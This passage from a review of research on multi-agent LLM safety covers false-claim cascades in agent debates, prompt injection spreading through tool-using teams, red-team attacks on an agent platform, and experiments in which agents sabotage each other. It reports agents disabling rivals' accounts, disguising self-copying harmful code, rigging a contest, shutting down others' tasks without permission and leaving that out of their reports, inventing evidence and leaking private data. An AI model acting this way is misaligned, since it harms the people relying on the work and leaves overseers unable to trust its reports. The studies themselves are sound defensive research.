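The experiment also measured the kind of cascade in the payment example. With three attackers, an agent that had not yet adopted the false answer did so in 9 per cent of rounds when no honest peer held it, and in 66 per cent when five or more did. In five of the six models, half of the eventual damage occurred within one round.

Agents that still knew the truth rejected the false claim in only 61.9 per cent of their turns, and otherwise mostly hedged or stayed silent. Those that rejected it were less likely to change their minds afterwards, though this doesn't prove that rejecting it was the reason.

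Better factual knowledge didn't guarantee resistance to attackers. Before the discussion, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85 per cent of one set of questions correctly. After facing three attackers, HY3 agents ended with the false answer on 25 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B agents on 80 per cent.

These results describe agents in an open conversation, with no warning about attackers and no instruction to check anything. They don't show how well the same models would do if one agent had the job of verifying claims.

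### When discussion loses the evidence

An agent can resist a false claim more easily if the facts that contradict it are still in the conversation. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how many facts remained. They divided news stories and ethical dilemmas into separate facts and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change someone's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting opinion. After every round, a language model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

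Many critical facts disappeared even without an attacker. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and could all read one another's messages, 32.2 per cent of the critical facts survived three rounds. The figures for Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 were 64.8 and 71.5 per cent. Discussion caused most of GPT-4.1's 67.8 per cent loss, since agents that went through three rounds without interacting lost only 19.2 per cent.

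A missing fact isn't always a problem, because any summary leaves things out. But Wan and colleagues also tested ethical cases that a single model judged correctly when it had the full story. After a discussion, the group judged almost a fifth of them incorrectly.

They then gave one member of a GPT-4.1 group an invented claim about a news story and an opinion opposed to the others'. The other agents had true but partial information. The false claim appeared in 58.9 per cent of final outputs, and 37.4 per cent of the honest agents included it in their own conclusions. Of the groups that picked up the claim early, only 12.6 per cent dropped it by the end. GPT-4.1 had identified every false claim when it could read the complete story, so the agents failed because they lacked the relevant facts or because of the discussion, not because the claims were too subtle for the model.

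Wan and colleagues report that 19.3 per cent of critical facts survived with the malicious agent, compared with 46.5 per cent without it. The second figure is puzzling because the attack used news stories, while 46.5 per cent is the main experiment's result for ethical dilemmas. If the right comparison is the main experiment's 32.2 per cent for news, the attacker's effect on retention was about half as large. The 58.9 per cent figure doesn't depend on this comparison.

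### Noticing that one source lies

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could work out for themselves that a source was unreliable. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted sources described overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but because the descriptions overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

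The company compared the models with two simple strategies. One averaged all the reports. The other excluded the liar as soon as its reports contradicted two other sources. As the liar became less truthful, the accuracy of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on the route decisions stayed near 85 per cent, while that of its Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible performance, and their ranking was the same in four scenarios.

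This liar was a much easier opponent than a trained insider. It followed a script and never tried to explain away a contradiction. The listener also made its decisions alone, without peers who might already have accepted the lie. The test is good evidence that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent reports, but it provides little evidence about whether they would resist an attacker that argues back.

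### Listening to the one member who knows

A lone dissenter is sometimes right. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which date back to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members share the facts that they alone know. *Consilience* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of such studies in people. Groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts known to one member, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

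Counting the first answers would have saved the company in the payment example. Here it would usually fail because each member's own information suggests the wrong answer, so the group needs discussion to reach the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains how researchers separate bad discussion from bad reasoning. They choose tasks that one agent can solve when it has all the facts, but that agents rarely get right before discussion. If a group still fails, the problem is in how its members share or use information.

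Anthropic's second test, described earlier, was of this kind. Each model took part in 400 discussions about choices such as hiring someone or buying property. Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly, but groups built on the other models did worse than a coin toss.

A group can fail such a task because the agent with the decisive fact doesn't realise that it matters, or gives up when the others seem to agree. The group can also fail because the agent states the fact clearly and the others disregard it. Anthropic's published scores don't separate these two kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

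### Why more trust or less trust is not enough

Anthropic points out that its two tests penalize opposite mistakes: the listener believes a source it should doubt, and the group fails to act on a fact that only one member knows. Making agents more suspicious would help with the liar but make them more likely to dismiss a colleague with important information, and making them more trusting would do the reverse.

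Suppose a single agent objects to the majority's view in 100 payment debates. In 50 of them it is honest and has decisive evidence, and in the other 50 it is lying. The company can choose how readily the group gives way. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Attitude to a lone objector | Honest objectors ignored | Liars believed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 35 | 10 | 45 |
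| Balanced | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Trusting | 10 | 35 | 45 |

Changing how much the group trusts objectors mostly trades one mistake, believing liars, for another, dismissing honest objectors. To reduce both, the agents must get better at telling liars from honest objectors. The best level of trust also depends on how common liars are, which the company may not know and an attacker can change.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) combined both problems in one experiment. Agents had to reconstruct a story from scattered observations, in some runs with a deceiver among them. Of the three models tested, Grok-4.5 did best without the deceiver and worst with it. Adding the deceiver reduced the share of Grok-4.5 groups in which most agents voted for the truth by 79 percentage points. This fits Anthropic's argument, since agents that readily accept what others report will recover more scattered facts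 but also believe more lies. With only three models, the pattern could be a coincidence.

Mythos 5 is a partial counterexample because it did best in both of Anthropic's tests. A more capable model can evidently make fewer mistakes of both kinds. However, Anthropic ran the tests separately, so no Mythos 5 agent had to decide whether a lone dissenter was lying or was the only one who knew the truth.

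People solve this problem with institutions and reputation rather than by choosing one level of trust for everybody. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Reputation similarly discourages lying by anyone who expects to be believed again. These arrangements change what happens when someone lies or is wrongly ignored, without making individuals better judges of truth. Groups of AI agents mostly lack an equivalent.

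In the payment group, for instance, the company could require a recheck of the bank register whenever an agent disputes an account number. An honest supplier agent could then stop the fraud without persuading anyone, while a lying objector would delay a genuine payment only until the check was complete. This works because the register can settle the dispute, whereas agents in the debates described here had little to rely on except their own knowledge and what the others told them.

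## Prompt injection and compromised members in teams that use tools

Agents with tools can check one another's claims by opening a register, a file or a web page, but an attacker may have written part of what they open. Cui and Du showed that injected text can take over one member of a debate, where the worst that member can do is spread a wrong answer. In a team with tools, a hijacked agent may also be able to delete records, send messages or make payments.

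### How injected text travels through a team

Suppose a bill contains hidden instructions, and only the orders agent reads the bill. The orders agent may repeat the instructions in its report, so the supplier agent receives them from a teammate rather than from an outside document. If the agents share a blackboard or a memory file, the instructions can stay there after the bill has been dealt with, and agents that start work next week will read them too. A hand-off can also pass the instructions on, because the agent that takes over often receives the whole conversation.

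Once the text reaches several agents, it can disrupt their coordination as well as mislead them. It might give the orders agent and the ledger agent incompatible instructions, send the bill to an agent that lacks the relevant records, or keep the group from ever marking the bill as settled.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of injected text that copies itself from agent to agent. In the simulated application, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and a chain of others turned its output into a finished answer. The self-copying text succeeded about 20 per cent less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when every agent saw all of it. Text that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. Limiting what agents can see therefore slows an infection, but it also makes it harder for them to share the facts they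 need.

Lee and Tiwari also put 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town, where they met in random pairs and talked. One agent started out infected, and the infection reached everyone within about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 in a town of 50. Each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, so the infection spread widely only when the injected text also raised its own importance score. Otherwise, it soon died out. Outside this simulation, a message has also spread between agents on a Microsoft platform.

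A malicious instruction may not need to be disguised if another agent relays it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a malicious request when it came from another agent.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared attack routes into a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

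| Where the injected text arrived | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Results and descriptions of tools | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the team | 28% |
| The user's request | 19% |

One attack on the orchestrator was meant to stop it from shutting down a process that the attacker had already compromised, and it succeeded 24 per cent of the time. The reported rates are high estimates because Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three models, reported the highest rate, and rewrote attacks that failed in early rounds.

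### Members that contradict each other

The TAMAS benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues also covers members that are malicious from the start. It has five settings (education, law, finance, healthcare and news), each with a team of four agents with different jobs. Each setting has ten cases for each of six attacks, for a total of 300, and the benchmark also includes 100 harmless tasks. The tools are simulated, and some are harmful, such as one that deletes all of a school's quiz records.

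Kavathekar and colleagues built the teams in AutoGen and CrewAI, two software frameworks for groups of agents. They tested ten models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows success rates in AutoGen, averaged over the ten models. In an impersonation attack, the user's request falsely claims to come from someone in authority.

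| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Free hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The contradicting agents, two members with similar roles, are the most direct test of induced disagreement. Depending on the model, they succeeded in 4 to 18 per cent of cases under an orchestrator and in 16 to 32 per cent with fixed turns. Each model faced only 50 such cases per team structure, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Under an orchestrator, direct injection succeeded about eight times as often as contradiction, so contradiction looks like a minor threat.

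#### What the score counts

In an injection attack, success is easy to verify, because the logs show whether an agent used the harmful tool. Contradicting agents leave no such evidence, so GPT-4o reads each log and chooses one of four labels:

- The team failed because of contradiction or derailment, which counts as a successful attack.
- The team refused the task.
- The team started the task and then refused.
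- The team attempted the task but failed.

Kavathekar and colleagues define the aim of this attack as either an unfinished task or a harmful output, but they instruct GPT-4o to label an attack successful only if it achieves both. If two agents argue over a diagnosis until the team gives up, and nobody produces anything harmful, GPT-4o has to label the attack "attempted but failed", even though it achieved one of its two stated aims. On average, GPT-4o gave that label to 90 per cent of cases under the orchestrator and 76 per cent of cases with fixed turns.

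The score therefore understates paralysis, because a harmless stall can never count as a successful attack. The size of the error is unknown. None of the four labels fits a team that ignores the contradiction and completes its task, so "attempted but failed" is the nearest match for that team too. This label lowers a team's overall safety score, so a team could score lower for withstanding the attack.

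Some teams would also have failed without any attack. On the harmless tasks, AutoGen teams used on average only 46 per cent of the tools they needed under an orchestrator, and 49 per cent with fixed turns. To measure the paralysis caused by the contradicting agents, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without them and compare how many the team completed. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which studies biased information injected into teams, has a similar control. It measures how much pairs of runs differ when nobody interferes.

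The results for Byzantine agents hint at how much requiring harm may affect the measured success rate. GPT-4o counts a Byzantine attack as a success if the task is unfinished and the Byzantine agent derailed the conversation. Under an orchestrator, the success rate is 44 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when harm is required. But Byzantine agents produce errors and nonsense as well as contradictions, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference.

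GPT-4o's labels were also least reliable for contradicting agents. Kavathekar and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on 140 logs. The F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 75 per cent for contradicting agents and averaged 89 per cent over all six attacks.

A strict definition also lowers the score for colluding agents, because it counts a case only when both use a harmful tool. Under an orchestrator, both did so in 4 per cent of cases, while at least one did in 22 per cent.

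Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an attack that they left out of the benchmark. A malicious agent used persuasive language on the other agents instead of acting itself, and it failed with every model, setting and team structure. Ju and colleagues' insider did great damage by argument alone, but they had trained it to do so. It also only had to change other agents' answers to exam questions, which may be easier than getting them to take a harmful action.

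### Blocking that spreads

A team can stall without any disagreement. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests injected text that makes an agent repeat a useless response and pass the same instruction to its neighbours. The paper counts an agent as blocked if, from some point on, it produces only that response. Because the instruction can look harmless, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still follow it.

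They ran the attack in AutoGen and Camel, another framework, with groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents that could all read one another's messages, and repeated each combination 10 times. The attack started from a random agent. The table shows the average share of agents blocked in groups of 10. The simpler attack, from earlier work, is also meant to trap agents in a loop that spreads.

| Model | CORBA, AutoGen | Simpler attack, AutoGen | CORBA, Camel | Simpler attack, Camel |
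|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |

In groups of three, CORBA blocked between 63 and 100 per cent of agents. Across all group sizes, the simpler attack blocked more agents than CORBA in 8 of the 24 combinations of model, framework and size, so much of the damage doesn't depend on CORBA's particular design. CORBA had a clearer advantage when agents could exchange messages only with certain neighbours. It blocked 83 per cent of agents in a chain, averaged over the four models, compared with 44 per cent for the simpler attack.

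These agents were talking freely and had no task to complete. The percentages measure how many agents stopped contributing, not how much work a team would lose. Blocking an orchestrator could stop all of its team's work, while a team with spare members might finish without the blocked ones.

### Disruption that looks like diligence

An agent that repeats one response forever is conspicuous. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied malicious members that keep to their roles and sound helpful. They tested four kinds of behaviour:

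- In *suboptimal fixation*, the agent keeps recommending a solution that is defensible but not the best.
- In *reframing misalignment*, it gradually moves the discussion to a different problem.
- In *fake injection*, it presents invented information as common knowledge. Despite the name, this isn't prompt injection.
- In *execution delay*, it raises so many minor concerns that the work takes much longer.

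All the teams ran on GPT-4o-mini. In some, peers discussed each question and voted. In others, a coordinator assigned the work. In a third kind, a hierarchy of agents planned the work, carried it out and checked it. Xie and colleagues used 100 questions from each of six sets of tasks. The table shows the share of programming tasks that the teams solved.

| Malicious member's behaviour | Peers | Coordinator | Layers |
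|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious member | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Suboptimal fixation | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| Reframing misalignment | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Fake injection | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| Execution delay | 77% | 70% | 73% |

Delay had little effect on the answers, but on general-knowledge questions it made teams of peers process 68 per cent more text, layered teams 53 per cent more and teams with a coordinator 33 per cent more. The extra processing may be enough for an attacker who wants to postpone a payment or run up a bill.

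When Xie and colleagues added three honest agents to a group of three peers in which one malicious member reframed the problem, accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 56 to 31 per cent, even though the malicious member's share of the votes had halved. More rounds of discussion also lowered accuracy. Voting can't correct the error if the honest agents are all solving the wrong problem by the time they vote.

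#### Finding the malicious member

Xie and colleagues also built a detector that estimates each agent's personality from its messages, using a six-trait psychological model that includes honesty. It then looks for changes in personality during the conversation and questions the agents to expose hidden aims. Its F1 scores ranged from 65 per cent for delay in teams of peers to 81 per cent for suboptimal fixation in layered teams. Agents that made no effort to hide were easier to find. In teams with a coordinator, the detector scored above 89 per cent on agents that stated false facts outright or had openly hostile personalities.

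Among peers, the detector found only 56 per cent of the delaying agents, and about a quarter of the agents it flagged were honest. All the conversations came from teams under attack, so a larger share of the flagged agents would be honest in ordinary use.

### Agreements that one member breaks

Some groups have to reach an agreement and then keep it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents share a resource such as a fishery. In every round, they discuss how much each should take and then decide individually. If they take too much, the resource runs out.

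One agent is uncooperative in one of six ways. It may be greedy, make false promises, threaten the others, punish them for breaking the rules, move first to dictate terms, or take more because it fears others are about to. A separate system of language models plans this agent's behaviour in advance and adjusts the plan after every round.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds, while uncooperative behaviour could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. Their detailed results are less clear-cut. The table shows the average number of rounds the resource lasted.

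| Model | All agents cooperative | One uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only groups built on the two OpenAI models always survived when everyone cooperated. Mistral 7B groups collapsed after one round with or without an uncooperative agent, so they can't be used to measure the effect of defection. The best evidence comes from the OpenAI models, where a single uncooperative agent at least halved how long the resource lasted, though one in five GPT-5-mini groups still lasted all 12 rounds.

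In the fishing game, an agent that catches too many fish will empty the lake whether or not the others believe what it says. Greedy agents and those that moved first caused the fastest collapse, while agents that made false promises took longer, which suggests that overfishing did more damage than deception. A silent program that took the same number of fish would have made a useful comparison.

### How team structure changes the damage

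An orchestrator seems to limit the harm that other members can do. In TAMAS, indirect injection and contradicting agents each succeeded about half as often under AutoGen's orchestrator as with fixed turns. In Xie and colleagues' programming tasks, invented information lowered the performance of a group of peers by 29 percentage points, but that of a team with a coordinator by only 11. Xie and colleagues suggest that a coordinator isolates the other members by giving each its own part of the work.

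This protection disappears if the attacker reaches the orchestrator. Direct injection does so immediately because the orchestrator reads the user's request first. In AutoGen, direct injection succeeded slightly more often under an orchestrator than in the other structures. More than half of the 14 attacks that Paul and Nandy tested targeted the orchestrator.

A central agent can also help an attack to spread. Zhou and colleagues tested CORBA on five network shapes and found it most effective in a star, where one agent connects all the others. It blocked 95 per cent of the agents in the star and peaked after about four turns, compared with 72 per cent and about six turns in a randomly connected network. A central agent may filter out false information if it checks what it receives, but if it only passes messages on, it gives the attacker a short route to every other agent.

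Knowing the structure isn't enough to predict what an attack will do. Across the seven models that ran in both TAMAS frameworks, contradicting agents succeeded against teams with an orchestrator in 11 per cent of cases in AutoGen and 21 per cent in CrewAI. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, repeated the CORBA attack on the same network, changing only the agents' roles. Depending on the roles, the attack blocked nearly every agent or had little effect. They argue that designers should pay as much attention to roles and patterns of interaction as to who can message whom.

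Structure also affects what honest agents can learn from one another. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), the choice of structure mattered about as much as the choice of model. When several branches of a team sent their findings to one agent, the combined result often left out information that only one branch had found. In the payment group, the missing information could be the supplier agent's report that the account number is wrong.

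### Whether newer models resist better

These attacks on teams mostly involved models from 2025 or earlier, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-5-mini, used in the fishing games, was among the newest. The older results don't show a simple trend towards resistance. In TAMAS, the commercial models resisted indirect injection better than the open ones, but direct injection worked about equally well on both. Under an orchestrator, indirect injection succeeded 16 per cent of the time against the commercial models and 39 per cent against the open ones.

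A more capable model can also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Lee and Tiwari found that their infection succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 agents often failed to copy the text correctly or did nothing useful with it, whereas GPT-4o agents followed it precisely once they accepted it. In groups of ten agents, CORBA also blocked the fewest when the agents ran on GPT-3.5, although this difference mostly disappeared in sparser networks.

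*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, working alone as a coding agent. Injection succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. A team that reads hundreds of outside documents gives an attacker many attempts, and one success may be enough to reach the other agents.

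*Bad Memory* (2026) tested three later models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with malicious instructions in their memory files, and all three were vulnerable to some degree. In one case, Opus 4.7 recognised an injected rule and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so the rule was still there in later sessions. If several agents shared the file, a more vulnerable one could read the rule and follow it.

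*INFUSE* (2026) also tests models only as single agents, though it covers 19 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such tests measure how easily an attacker can take over the first member of a team, but not whether the other members would detect the compromise.

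## Long-running agents that turned on one another

The teams in the previous section mostly came together for a single task. Other agents run for weeks, remember their dealings with each other, work for different people and have no orchestrator to settle their disputes. In 2026, researchers published several accounts of conflicts between such agents, only some of which an attacker had helped cause.

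### Staged attacks on a platform of over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks that the company staged on its own internal platform to find weaknesses. More than 100 agents used the platform, each on behalf of a person. They ran on OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and it could then post in a public forum, send private messages, trade goods or transfer money.

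Agents voted each other's contributions up or down, and an agent whose score fell too low lost access to some of its tools. By the time of the exercise, the agents had weeks of shared history and established reputations.

#### A false accusation

In one test, the attacker manipulated an agent, called Bob in the write-up, into posting a made-up warning that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few other agents to vote for the post and add comments that seemed to confirm it, but never posted anything directly.

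The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up supporting evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. An agent with a low score could lose its tools, so defending the accused was risky. Votes and comments made the post more visible, which attracted more agents and more invented evidence.

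Huang and colleagues measured a similar cascade with factual questions, but an accusation is harder to check than a factual claim. An agent on the platform could look through its own messages from Charlie, but finding nothing wrong in them wouldn't prove that Charlie had behaved well towards everyone else.

The total of 299 comments makes the reaction look more widespread than it was, because Bob wrote 108 of them and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. The attacker had nudged some of those 41 agents, but Microsoft Research doesn't say how many. It also doesn't say how many comments an ordinary popular thread gets, and agents that wake every few minutes might fill any thread. It doesn't report whether Charlie's score fell or Charlie lost any tools. The test shows that agents can join in discrediting an innocent member, but not that they would go on to disable it.

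The attack was also hard to trace. Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. In another test, an agent rewrote the attacker's short request as a friendly questionnaire before sending it to the victim, removing every sign of where the request came from. In such a case, an operator who punished the apparent culprit would be punishing another victim of the attack.

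#### Three accounts that vouched for each other

A cautious agent might ask others to confirm a claim before acting on it. In the next test, the attacker exploited this habit by registering three agents with official-sounding names, which required no special access. All three contacted the same victims about a fake audit, and each named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. The three were Sybil identities, all controlled by the attacker, so any agent that followed the suggestion was checking the claim with the attacker who made it.

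Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the platform's logs contained no record of it.

The attacker had varied the wording of the messages and planned to space them out so they would seem unrelated. But the first of these victims heard from all three accounts within eight seconds and still complied. Other agents refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't report how many agents complied and how many refused.

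The victims here handed over private information and changed their own instructions, whereas the Sybil identities in Cui and Du's debates only changed answers. The payment group would face the same problem if the supplier agent tried to confirm a new account number on a bill by asking two contacts listed on the same bill.

#### A message that kept circulating

An attacker can also keep agents from their work without setting them against each other. In a further test, one agent received a message with instructions to hand over its owner's private data and then pass the message on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused more than 100 language model calls, all charged to the agents' owners, and used capacity the agents might have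 needed for other tasks.

#### Warnings that spread too

A few agents became more cautious during the exercise, although nobody had told them to. One regularly warned others about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The manifesto spread in much the same way as the accusation against Charlie, through a popular post that other agents read and repeated. Agents on a forum can therefore learn from one another to resist an attack or to join one. Microsoft Research had no comparison group of agents that never saw the manifesto, so it can't say how many of the later refusals the manifesto caused.

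These case studies show that each attack can work on a platform with realistic features, but they give no success rates, and Microsoft Research itself calls for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks. Researchers have started to build some. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) plants invented claims in messages and simulated web articles to study how the claims spread and persist. *CLASHarness* (2026) gives an agent contradictory claims from its peers and a computer workspace where it can find out which is true.

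### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also conflict when nobody has lied to them. Suppose a manager tells the orders agent to get the €48,000 bill paid today, while a lawyer tells the ledger agent to stop all payments to that supplier. Each agent follows a legitimate instruction but sees that something keeps undoing its work.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on this kind of conflict, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Each run had three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a fourth machine that held a Python program. The researchers told every agent to convert the program to another language, but they gave each one a different target language and did not mention the other two agents. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs for each model.

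The agents soon noticed that something was interfering with their work. Agents built on every model tested assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others and protect their own work. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Some of this code could copy itself. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

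Other agents really were undoing the agents' work, but only because they were following their own instructions. The agents misjudged this motive, so sabotage seemed to them like self-defence.

#### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- *Force*: one agent locked the others out by taking away their access.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents gave up.
- *Truce*: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
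- *Not settled*: the conflict was still going on when the four hours ended.

About 118 of the 120 episodes (98 per cent) with Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Agents made truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left notes for each other in files and in the program's change history, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly.

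The 98 per cent figure reflects only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. On a system that customers depended on, the lockout would already have done damage by then. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

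#### Why a truce may not be a success

No language could satisfy all three instructions, so the agents could not reach a valid consensus. Someone had to change the instructions, and only the people who gave them had the authority to.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one contest, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result. This ended the sabotage, but it also meant that two agents had abandoned their users' instructions because of a test designed by a rival.

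Anthropic suspects that to coordinate well without supervision, an agent must consider what the others are trying to do and how they will react to its actions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this. Anthropic also suspects that an agent must know when to stop and defer to a person, which is hard to combine with the independence that makes agents useful.

#### What the experiment leaves open

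The researchers created the contradiction on purpose and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. The results therefore show what happens once such a conflict has begun, but can't be used to estimate how often one begins in ordinary use. Anthropic gives no details of the real case that inspired the experiment.

Each episode also used three copies of one model. If that model tends to suspect sabotage, all three agents start out suspicious. Models from other companies can also suspect sabotage. *Trilemma* (2026) records agents that dealt with each other on behalf of different employees. In one exchange, an agent built on Kimi K3 decided that another employee's agent was engaged in "sabotage-by-stalemate" and confronted it. This is a single example, and the other agent may really have been stalling.

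A group of agents that use different models may behave differently from a group that all use the same one. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. Agents could pass proposals with 70 per cent of the vote, including proposals to penalise or delete an agent.

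The towns diverged within a week, and their outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. Agents in the mixed-model town behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town. However, each kind of town ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A population could also collapse without fighting, because agents that failed to maintain their resources gradually lost the ability to act.

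### How often agents break someone else's work

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to the first attack in a conflict like Anthropic's. The researchers asked agents to do a job that needed a resource another task was already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. They first checked that the new job worked when the resource was free and failed when it was occupied. The agent could technically stop the existing task, but nobody had given it permission to do so.

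The benchmark has 268 such cases. Across 17 models and three agent frameworks, the agent finished its own job and broke the existing task in 44.5 per cent of runs. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent that had to train a model shut down a program that was using the graphics processor. In another, an agent built on Qwen3.8-Max needed a room for a client meeting, so it cancelled a team's regular meeting. Neither agent mentioned what it had shut down or cancelled in its final report.

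Agents' failure to notice the conflict doesn't explain most of the damage. Agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 68.5 per cent of runs where they explicitly recognised the conflict, compared with 36.1 per cent of runs where they did not. Even agents that told the user about the conflict usually acted without waiting for an answer.

The best combination of model and framework, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, broke the existing task in 25.2 per cent of runs, and the worst did so in 61.2 per cent. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, the overall rate fell by only about six percentage points, to 38.2 per cent. A sentence that allowed agents to stop other processes if necessary raised the rate by about the same amount.

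The existing tasks in *ClashBench* were mostly ordinary programs, which can't retaliate. If the task belonged to another agent, that agent would find its work broken and often have no explanation. In 31.9 per cent of the runs where an agent deliberately displaced the existing task and finished its own, its final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. Without an explanation, the other agent has to guess at the motive, and Anthropic's agents guessed wrong.

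Every case had conflict built into it, so Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often such damage happens in practice. Most combinations of case and settings also ran only once.

### A lie or a contradiction can be enough

Microsoft Research's agents attacked Charlie with words, while Anthropic's agents attacked each other's accounts and programs. The two studies show that a false claim alone can turn a group of agents against an innocent member, and that agents can also sabotage each other solely because their instructions conflict, even if every message they receive is true.

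Neither study shows an attacker deliberately starting a conflict like the one Anthropic observed. On Microsoft's platform, the attacker's lie produced hostile comments, not lockouts or sabotage. In Anthropic's experiment, the contradictory instructions came from the researchers, who had the authority to give them. An outside attacker would have to get several agents to accept such instructions, and some might refuse.

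It is also unclear how long an attacker could keep capable agents fighting. Nearly all of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents made peace, but nobody was trying to stop them. A truce might be harder to reach if the group included an insider like the one Ju and colleagues trained to prevent agreement. No published study has tested this.

### Two weeks with six agents and twenty researchers

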